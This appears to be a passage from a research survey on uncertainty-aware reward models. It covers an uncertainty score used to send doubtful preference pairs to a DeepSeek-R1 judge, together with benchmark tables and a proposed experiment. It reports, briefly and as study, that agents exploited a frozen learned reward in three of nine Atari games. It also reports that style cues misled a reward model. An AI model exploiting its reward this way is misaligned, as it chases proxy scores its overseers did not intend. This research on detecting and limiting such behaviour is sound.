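On both benchmarks, u was higher on average than on the dataset that supplied the training pairs, and the model made more mistakes on pairs with a high u. But by the model's own measure, the benchmark pairs weren't very far from the training data. Before training, v is about 1,000 at the settings used, so u could reach about 100 for a completely unfamiliar pair. A u of 1.45 lowers a predicted preference of 88% to 80%, and fewer than 2% of the RewardBench pairs had a u above that.

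Some of the errors also come from stylistic cues. RM-Bench pairs are built to exploit a preference for certain styles, and the model was right only 44.9% of the time on the hardest part of the benchmark. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so this score suggests that style misled the model.

Xu and colleagues use u to decide when to ask for help. If u exceeds a threshold, they send the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. For comparison, they also sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench:

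| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved about 69% of the improvement from sending every pair, while sending random pairs achieved about 45%. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the uncertainty score u may partly measure how difficult a pair is rather than how unfamiliar it is.

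They then trained Llama itself with these predictions. For each prompt, Llama wrote four responses, and each response's training signal was its average predicted reward difference from the other three. If DeepSeek-R1 had compared a pair, its verdict counted as a difference of 2, 0 or −2. The win rate against an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was:

| Training signal | Share of pairs sent | Win rate |
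|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | – | 24.5% |
| Preference model only | 0% | 28.1% |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 18.3% | 29.8% |
| Random pairs sent | 17.5% | 28.5% |

The intervals around these figures extend about two points either way, so the advantage of sending uncertain pairs could be chance. When fewer pairs were sent, choosing uncertain ones still beat choosing at random on this benchmark, but on MT-Bench, choosing at random did slightly better when the smallest share was sent.

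When a pair is uncertain but stays below the threshold, this agent's prediction moves towards no preference, which can favour an unfamiliar response over a bad familiar one. The agent therefore isn't cautious in the sense of maximising a lower bound. For a pair above the threshold, the system asks a judge for a verdict. Similarly, Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 to detect unfamiliar inputs and defer to a human operator. They wanted rewards to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that it would seek good ones and avoid bad ones, but they saw no principled solution. Asking for verdicts on unfamiliar responses can serve both purposes if the judge is reliable on them.

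Newer reward models with uncertainty estimates are mostly tested differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts quantiles of the reward, such as the value that the reward has a 10% chance of falling below. The paper compares this method with ensembles, dropout, Bayesian last layers and others by measuring each method's prediction error on the half of the test examples it is more certain about. A method can do well on this test even if its uncertainty doesn't grow outside the training data. The quantiles come from a small network on top of a language model. If such a network has ReLU units and unbounded features, the gap between two quantiles also changes linearly far from the training data and can even shrink.

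Ensembles also have a mixed record in an older use. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among reward models to choose which clips to show their judges. When Ibarz and colleagues tried this, it did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed updates to the reward model.

### Bounds, uncertainty and what the agents did

| Test | Bounded | Made uncertain | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
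| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen reward | Pixel values only | Nothing | Exploited the reward in three of nine games |
| Ibarz and colleagues, continued feedback | Pixel values only | Nothing | No lasting exploitation |
| Michaud and colleagues, two goals | Pixel values only | Nothing | Did as well as with the true reward |
| Gulcehre and colleagues, Double DQN | Nothing | Nothing | Fell behind as the data shrank |
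| Gulcehre and colleagues, full method | Values of missing actions, relative to logged ones | Nothing | Beat the other offline methods on 37 games |
| Yu and colleagues, reward minus penalty | Nothing | Responses with hard-to-predict features | Kept 81.1% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, against 71.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, SNGP head | Predicted reward difference | Pairs with features unlike the training pairs | Won 29.8% of comparisons, against 28.1% |

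None of these experiments moves an input step by step away from the training data while recording the predicted reward, the estimated uncertainty and the true reward. The simulated robots from the T-REX experiments would suit this test, because their learned rewards come from ReLU networks and the researchers know the true reward. One could make the true reward fall above some speed, train the reward models only on slower runs, and let agents maximise each model's predicted reward with and without a penalty for uncertainty. A second set of robots, with a misleading cue such as a light that comes on during good runs, would show how much of the loss in true reward occurs at ordinary speeds.
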